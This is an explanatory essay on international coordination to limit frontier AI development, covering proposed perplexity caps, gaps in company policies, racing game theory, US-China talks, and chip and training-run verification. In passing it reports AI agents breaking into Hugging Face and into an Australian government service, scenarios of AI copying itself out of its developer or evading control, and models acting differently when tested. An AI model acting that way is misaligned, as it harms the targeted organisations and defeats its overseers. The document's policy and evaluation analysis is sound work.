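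Developers need a common measure to set a shared limit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76.

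Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with two objections. The first was that the scores aren't comparable, because each company measures the loss on its own code. If one company's code is more repetitive than another's, its models will get a lower loss without being more capable, and it will reach a common limit sooner. The second was that a company could choose a harder test to give itself more room before reaching the limit.

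Kaplan's other objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If companies cap pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and Anthropic warns that this may be more dangerous. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as reasoning step by step.

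Both objections concern the measure, and developers could meet them by using a common set of secret test texts and limiting several measures at once. The proposal's omissions are more serious, because Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI has published its own scores and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's, so the rivals have at least begun to negotiate about something specific. But the race model suggests that publishing scores is also risky, because until the companies agree on a limit, each can see from the scores how close the others are.

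### What company policies leave uncovered

Without a shared limit, the industry depends on the safety policies each company writes for itself. Anthropic has safety levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind has critical capability levels. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that such policies control a single company's decisions well but prepare poorly for what several organisations would have to do together after prevention fails.

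Mengesha lists events for which the policies have no clear trigger or response. An AI might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the danger was. A cyberattack might disable biosafety systems in research laboratories, or criminals might use agents on a large scale. In each case, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would have to act together, and they may not have discussed how to do so beforehand.

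The Hugging Face attack was a mild example. OpenAI took days to realise that the agents described in the announcement were its own. If all developers had agreed in advance to check their agents as soon as anyone reported such an attack, they might have found the source sooner.

Company policies can also weaken one another. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This is understandable for a single company, since its restraint achieves less once another developer has introduced the same danger. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for them all. Mengesha approves of a company stating openly how it will respond to others, but regrets that the response here is to relax safeguards. Companies could instead promise to add safeguards,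 or to pause, if their rivals do.

Companies also have little incentive to fill the gap. Everyone benefits when a company is ready for a crisis, but the company that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the cost. A precise public plan would limit what its managers could do later. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. In experiments based on climate change, players can pay into a common fund to keep the group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, their contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers face much the same uncertainty, and a proposal with no number for its first limit does not remove it.

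Other industries prepare for emergencies jointly. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during one. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and test them in drills. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and those that failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met could forfeit a bond.

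The registry would be most useful for failures that leave time to respond, and would do little about a catastrophe that nobody survives. It also couldn't force a company to file an ambitious plan. But it requires less of companies than a joint pause, because companies that disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell one another what they would do if it began. Losing a bond would deter a company only if the bond were larger than what the company expected to gain by carrying on, and that gain could be very large in a race to superintelligence.

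## Coordination among states

No authority can legally bind a powerful government to its promises the way a government can bind a company, so an agreement between states lasts only while each member prefers it to acting alone. How hard that is to achieve depends on how many states have to join and what each would gain by cheating.

### Kinds of global public good

A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the total contributed doesn't always determine how much of a public good is provided. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours build. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this idea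 to countries and sorts global public goods into types, four of which are useful here.

- Best effort: the largest single effort decides the result. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one country that can deflect it protects everyone.
- Total effort: contributions add up. The climate responds to the world's total emissions, so every cut helps a little and a few refusals do limited damage.
- Weakest link: the smallest effort decides the result. Smallpox could return to any country until health workers had stopped it in the last one, Somalia, in 1977.
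- Mutual restraint: every country has to refrain from something. The world avoids nuclear war only if every country with nuclear weapons refrains from using them.

A weakest-link good requires every country to act, including the poorest and worst governed, whereas mutual restraint requires something only of countries that could do the forbidden thing. Bhutan, for example, has no nuclear missiles, so its position on launching them matters little.

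Preventing an uncontrolled superintelligence depends mainly on mutual restraint. One capable state can undo the others' restraint by defecting, but a state without the necessary chips or engineers cannot defect. Other parts of the transition tolerate more error. Alignment research is close to a best-effort good, because one team that finds a reliable method can publish it for everyone, although developers still have to use it. Defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks depends more on everyone's combined effort.

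### How many states have to take part

Suppose that each state able to build a superintelligence has an independent 99% chance of keeping to a ban. If all 193 United Nations members could build one, the chance that they would all comply would be 14%. If only three could, it would be 97%.

The number of states that need to agree is now close to the lower figure. The United States and China have nearly all the leading developers, and Parrack estimates that even China has only about a ninth of American compute. An agreement between these two, supported by the few states that the chip supply depends on, would cover almost everyone who could defect, without needing the other 180 or so states.

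Some of those other states still matter because they have data centres. A company that can't train a model at home might rent chips abroad, as Chinese companies already do. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would need similar rules for any country with enough chips to rent out.

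States without leading developers can also close their markets to unsafe AI companies. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) says every country should do this to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Losing a small country's market would cost a company little, but losing the European Union's would cost it a great deal.

The number of states able to build a superintelligence will probably grow. If the compute needed halved every year, a state would need only about 3% of the original amount after five years. A ban could therefore start with two members, but it would have to add more as the compute requirement fell, or limit the chips themselves. The longer people want the ban to last, the closer it has to come to including every state.

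### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people had been able to make them from glass, metal and a battery instead of rare materials that states can guard.

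Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, states can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them too.

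Bostrom discusses two remedies. Preventive policing would let governments stop destructive acts before they happen. In an extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. Preventive policing mainly addresses dangers that individuals or small groups can create. Stronger global governance would address dangers that arise because powerful states have an incentive to act destructively. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he accepts that both remedies carry serious risks.

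The main objection is that such power could become a permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that free countries have helped undermine totalitarian ones, partly by showing people there that life could be better. A totalitarian world government would have no free neighbours. With good enough surveillance, it could also find its opponents before they organised.

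A world authority set up to prevent an AI catastrophe could itself cause one, if a permanent seizure of power counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the authority cut the risk of losing control of AI from 20% to 5%, but had an independent 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The combined risk would be 14.5%, which is still an improvement. If the chance of tyranny were 20%, the combined risk would be 24%, and people would be safer without the authority.

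The choice is less stark for superintelligence at the moment, because training the leading models takes very large data centres, which inspectors can monitor without watching everyone's private lives. Authority over those data centres would still be considerable in an economy that runs on AI, but much narrower than the power Bostrom describes. If costs fell enough for a small group to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, a ban would need something much closer to the freedom tag. Governments that want to avoid that choice have a reason to act while training still depends on large data centres.

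### When racing pays

Whether two capable states can hold back from racing to superintelligence depends on what each expects to gain by racing. Suppose each chooses either to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it dominates the other and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 2.

The winner might also lose control of what it builds. For simplicity, suppose this would be as bad for both countries as losing the race, so each would get 0. The table shows A's expected payoffs, and B faces the same choice.

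| What A does | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races, if the winner always keeps control | 4 | 2 |
| A races, if the winner loses control half the time | 2 | 1 |

If the winner always keeps control, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

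If the winner loses control half the time, A should still race if B races, but it should hold back if B does. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. Neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but each might race anyway for fear that the other will.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds 25%. Above that point, as the danger grows, A can be less sure that B will hold back and still have reason to do so itself. When the chance of losing control is 30%, A should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that B will too. That threshold falls to 50% when the chance is 50%, and to 20% when the chance is 75%.

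Both countries have to believe in the danger, though. If A puts the chance of losing control at 50% and B puts it at 10%, B will race whatever A does, so A should race too. A country with strong evidence of the danger therefore has a reason to show it to its rival.

The example also favors racing, because many people think losing control would be far worse than losing to a rival. Suppose losing control has a payoff of −10, and a 20% chance of happening if one country races and 40% if both do, because they take fewer precautions. If B races, A can now expect −2 by holding back and −2.8 by racing. A should hold back whatever B does.

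### The case for racing and the case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's. They first set out a strong case for racing, which assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that the first country to control it will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gains this advantage, and that a rival is already racing or probably will. Many Americans who accept these assumptions fear that China would use the advantage to spread and entrench authoritarian rule. In 2024 a US commission on relations with China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

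There are other reasons to race. If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means more people will die of them. Alignment researchers may need advanced systems to study and, later, to use as assistants, so slowing AI could also slow the research that would make it safe. An intelligence explosion might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases several largely independent risks, and that aligning AI would directly remove only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. A small group could still seize power, and people could still gradually hand control to AI. A country that expects its rival to dominate it could attack first, and a series of AI-driven disruptions could wear down society until it collapses.

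Racing could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one country find its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival has to worry that a first strike could destroy them all, and may keep its weapons ready to launch at the slightest warning. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to call one another before responding.

On alignment, the paper observes that if a country moves through each level of AI capability twice as fast, its researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems or use it for safety work. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when it finds some. The point about time is a good reply to the claim that alignment research needs advanced AI, because even if it does, researchers also need time to work with that AI.

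Winning the race may also bring less advantage than it seems to. To dominate a rival, a country might need a lead of many generations of AI, rather than one. Rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing a model or attacking a data centre. The paper rates AI companies' security at about 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means protection against the most capable states. If no country can gain a decisive advantage, losing the race is less frightening, so every country has less reason to join it.

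The paper's payoff table supports a narrower conclusion than its text. To reflect the added risks, the table lowers the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, but it leaves the payoff for racing alone at 4, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The same risks would surely affect a country that raced alone, if perhaps less severely, and lowering its payoff below 3 would turn the game into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly rely instead on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does by offering to cooperate, and perhaps by deterrence. They are unsure what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

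The case for racing is strongest on this point. Someone convinced that China will race regardless can accept most of the paper and still want the United States to win.

### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust, because neither country would benefit if AI systems began to copy themselves, evade control or help someone make a biological weapon. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments are unlikely to agree soon about surveillance, censorship or military AI, but that a pact wouldn't require them to.

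Wagman proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or halt in certain kinds of development, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Acting on early signs matters because a government that waits until a model can evade control may be too late.

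Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that complies gets 3, and one that cheats without being noticed gets 4. If the other side catches it and starts racing too, both get 2. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 50%. If sanctions take another 1 from the cheater, that threshold falls to a third. The pact could therefore survive even if the parties missed many violations.

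Coordination among states works only if they catch cheating early enough to respond. A country that discovers a secret project after it has produced a superintelligence may have no way to punish anyone. The warning signs are another weak point, because each government would have to trust numbers from the other's companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet agree on how to compare their models.

### Calls for international rules

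The largest public push for restraint came at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. As Aguirre recounts, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the departing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common tests and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

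None of the 22 countries could stop the race by holding back, so their declaration has little direct effect. It might still help persuade the countries that could.

China's government is more supportive of global rules, at least in public. In July Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His proposal was general, and he did not offer to limit Chinese models.

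*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, gives a better idea of what Chinese experts think. It drew on contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and many other organisations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, deception and self-replication, which overlaps a good deal with the dangers Wagman hopes the two governments can agree on. The report recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the model down. It also recommends that countries make their safety tests comparable, check that companies keep their commitments and respond to incidents together.

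However, Qiao and colleagues consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing at present, and think people understand too little about what could trigger a catastrophe. The report leaves out military AI and does not represent any government's position. It is good evidence that Chinese experts take loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that China's leaders think it likely enough to make racing unattractive.

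The report also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Countries that don't collect such reports will have little incident information to share with each other.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change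 of administration in Washington, mainly because of who staffed it.

More than two years then passed without official talks (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao, of Tsinghua University, wants the two countries to cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and they settled its outline when Xi visited the United States in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

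The incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese servers the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation could ease tensions. But the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, whom it cites, argues that without shared criteria either side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

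A government also can't report an incident that its own companies haven't noticed. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. And if only two countries share a channel, other affected countries get no warning through it. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out a broader agenda in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. If each side learned how the other's models misbehave, they might come closer to agreeing that there is danger, as a stag hunt requires. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails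 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He once said this covered any military decision, and then said it covered only major operations, which would leave much more to machines. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but mentions no military agreement. Even the broader version would limit only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build whatever AI they like.

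Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The mid-November chip restrictions came only days before the meeting. They may lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for safety work, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them to test a fragile détente. A Chinese official could reasonably take the restrictions as a sign that the United States intends to race.

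Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI down, but also against ruling it out. By early December, they had agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to delay or forgo any model. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

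## Monitoring and verification

If the United States and China ever agree to limit AI, each will want to check that the other is complying. Verification means the technical and human methods for doing this. Some violations are much harder to detect than others, which matters because the argument for a small margin of error rests partly on the premise that violations are hard to detect. A hundred thousand AI chips are easier to find than a better training method, which fits on a memory stick, because the chips fill a very large building and use as much electricity as a city.

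### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement to hold back superintelligence could break down in five places.

- Chips: a country could keep some of its AI chips out of sight.
- Data centres: it could build or convert a site that nobody else knows about.
- Training runs: it could use chips that everyone knows about to train a forbidden model.
- Research: its scientists could find methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train.
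- Use inside companies: a developer could put an unreleased model to work on building its successor.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips, because secret data centres can be hard to find. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of them hold AI chips. A site with 5,000 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022) draws about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so one more would be hard to notice. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several distant sites, so inspectors can't look only for enormous sites.

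Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but millions of older ones are already in use, and in 2024 there seemed to be no central record of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that intelligence agencies and police find these older chips by combining company reports, supply records, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Its draft treaty, written at MIRI, would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside monitored sites.

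Such a low limit would delay a banned training run. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴, the draft's threshold for banning a training run. A hidden site with 5,000 would reach that total in less than three days, but a run a thousand times larger would take it more than six years. The risk from a hidden site therefore depends on how much training a dangerous model requires, which nobody knows.

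### The available mechanisms

Scher and Thiergart list about a hundred mechanisms and assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars. The table gives their November 2024 ratings for eight of these mechanisms. The times are for research and development.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Feasibility and time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Where declared chips are | High, under 1 year | Inspectors need access, and may never see undeclared chips |
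| Chips that report their location | Whether a chip has moved | High, 2–4 years | Each chip's digital key has to stay secret |
| Satellites | New data centres, chip factories and power supplies | High, under 1 year | AI data centres look much like other industrial buildings |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the chips could join a large training run | High, under 1 year | New training methods may need less communication |
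| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Whether the run happened as declared | Medium, 1–5 years | Both sides have to trust the data centre that repeats it |
| Tamper-proof monitors beside the chips | What the chips are computing | Medium, 2–5 years | Both sides have to trust the monitors |
| Secure model testing | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Medium, 1–4 years | Current chips may not be secure enough, and tests can miss dangers |
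| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation that people know about | High, under 1 year | People may be too loyal or too frightened to talk |

Inspectors could hinder training without preventing the use of finished models by letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only over slow links with anything outside the group. Training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large updates, while a finished model that answers questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors would use cameras and visits to confirm that the equipment hadn't been changed, without having to read the country's code. The limits would also block some harmless work, such as generating video.

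Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The data centre's operator keeps a record of the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors choose a few segments, rerun them at a site that both countries trust, and compare the results with the record. They can then add up the computing time used by all the work they have checked and see whether enough is left over for a secret project.

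Small gaps in this accounting can matter a lot. Suppose a country has 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' working time. The missing 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips running all the time.

A tamper-proof monitor is a small, secure computer that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed box and could destroy the chip if someone interferes with it. Engineers could fit these monitors to existing chips, which would be quicker than redesigning the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect development to take one to two years and mass production about another year. Each country would also need to be confident that the other had not built in a secret way around the monitor.

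Inspectors can often do without new technology if governments give them enough access. They could start counting chips and reading code almost immediately, but a government may guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Better verification hardware would expose fewer secrets, but it takes years to develop, so Scher and Thiergart want work on it to begin before governments decide they need it. They also doubt that any of these mechanisms would withstand a superintelligence. The most serious attack on a data centre today might involve 1,000 people, but a state with AI at the level of human experts might assign 100,000 AI workers to one.

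Research is the hardest of the five to check. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to leading AI models or chips, so inspectors could interview them and notice if many disappeared into secret work. But this works only if people do the research. When AI leads a quarter of a company's research and development, as it did at Anthropic in August, fewer people need to know about a project, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers. Developers could try to train AI systems to refuse to help break a treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimate this would take "1–100? years".

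### Detection before the danger

Inspectors can take time to catch some violations, but they have to catch a dangerous one while someone can still stop it. Suppose a covert project has a 10% chance of discovery each month. The chance that it stays hidden for n months is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of discovery is 72% over a year but only 27% over three months.

| Time until the project becomes dangerous | Chance of discovery with one method | Chance with three independent methods |
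|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 72% | 98% |
| 6 months | 47% | 85% |
| 3 months | 27% | 61% |
| 1 month | 10% | 27% |

Several mediocre verification methods can together be as effective as one very good one, provided that no single trick or corrupt official can defeat them all.

Other countries also need time to respond. If they take two months to agree on what to do, they have to discover a 12-month project within its first ten months, and the chance that one method discovers it in time falls from 72% to 65%. For a three-month project, they have only the first month, and the chance falls from 27% to 10%.

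More efficient algorithms shrink the margin further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If a secret project would take 12 months today, the same chips could finish it in four months after one year of such progress, and in about six weeks after two. If inspectors still had a 10% chance of finding the project each month, their overall chance of discovering it would fall from 72% to 34% and then to 13%. To have a 72% chance of catching a three-month project, they would need a monthly chance of 34%.

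This is a strong reason for an agreement to cover research as well as chips. If researchers stop publishing better algorithms, a secret project has to find its own, probably with fewer people. The threefold figure comes from years before AI did much of the research, so the decline could now be faster without restrictions.

Governments can also gain time by making cheating slower. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take at least 25 years, and even a 1% chance of discovery each month would add up to a 95% chance over that period. This may be a more realistic aim than near-perfect detection, because a country with few hidden chips would train slowly even if nobody detected it.

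More sensitive checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors monitor 1,000 sites and each site has a 1% monthly chance of a false alarm, they will have about ten false alarms to investigate every month. This backlog could delay the investigation of a real violation, and repeated false accusations could wreck the agreement.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly to find it. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. "Timely detection" means discovering the loss before the country could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to do this within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched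 uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that still needs enrichment.

An AI agreement would need similar figures. Its significant quantity would be a number of chips, and its deadline would depend on how long those chips take to train a dangerous model. But the number of chips needed keeps falling as training becomes more efficient, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was 50 years ago. If a dangerous model requires 100,000 chips this year and efficiency triples annually, it will require about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Negotiators would have to set the limit well below the number that is dangerous today or lower it regularly, and a country with many chips might resist each reduction. A finished model is also easier to steal than plutonium, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

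The IAEA failed seriously in Iraq in the 1980s. Its inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. They learned its extent only after the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then sought stronger powers to look for undeclared activity, which countries have been able to grant since 1997 by signing an additional protocol. A chip registry would have the same weakness if inspectors checked only the chips a government chose to register.

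### CFC-11 and Soviet biological weapons

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that was once common in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production by 2010. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration was falling too slowly, and concluded that someone had probably been making it again since about 2012. A team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the extra emissions to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

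The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

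The main difference was that CFC-11 crossed borders, so scientists could measure it in the air without China's permission, whereas the convention gave nobody the right to inspect a Soviet laboratory. Another difference was that private companies made and used the gas, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once the evidence was public. The Soviet government ran the weapons programme itself and used its secret police to hide it.

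Secret AI research is more like the Soviet programme, because it produces no telltale gas, it looks much like legitimate work, and a government might run it. Without inspections, an AI treaty could fail in the same way. Tracking chips would improve the treaty's prospects and bring it closer to nuclear safeguards, because inspectors can count chips and governments can control their supply. If a company cheats against its government's wishes, the CFC-11 case is more relevant, because the government can shut the project down.

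Even in the successful case, about six years passed between the first new emissions and the first public report. The delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly. If a method takes six years on average to expose a violation, and discovery is equally likely in any month, it has only about a 15% chance of exposing the violation in the first year. An AI treaty would need much faster detection than either case provides.

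In both cases, insiders helped expose the violation. This supports including interviews and whistleblower protection in an AI treaty, although Pasechnik came forward 14 years after the convention took effect.

### Evaluators inside companies

Counting a company's chips doesn't reveal how its models behave or what its staff do when something goes wrong. For a long time, outside testers mostly examined finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is inadequate because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, many risks depend on the company's own procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the Hugging Face attack, which arose well before the final stage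 of development, supports its argument.

The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use and talk to staff. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive such access.

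The team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

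Early results suggest that close access is useful. METR's November assessment revealed information about Anthropic's faster progress and its early-warning threshold that outsiders could not easily have learned from a released model. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than it describes for the embedded team, but METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place for its own AI agents in July.

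OpenAI began a more limited programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, or that of their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

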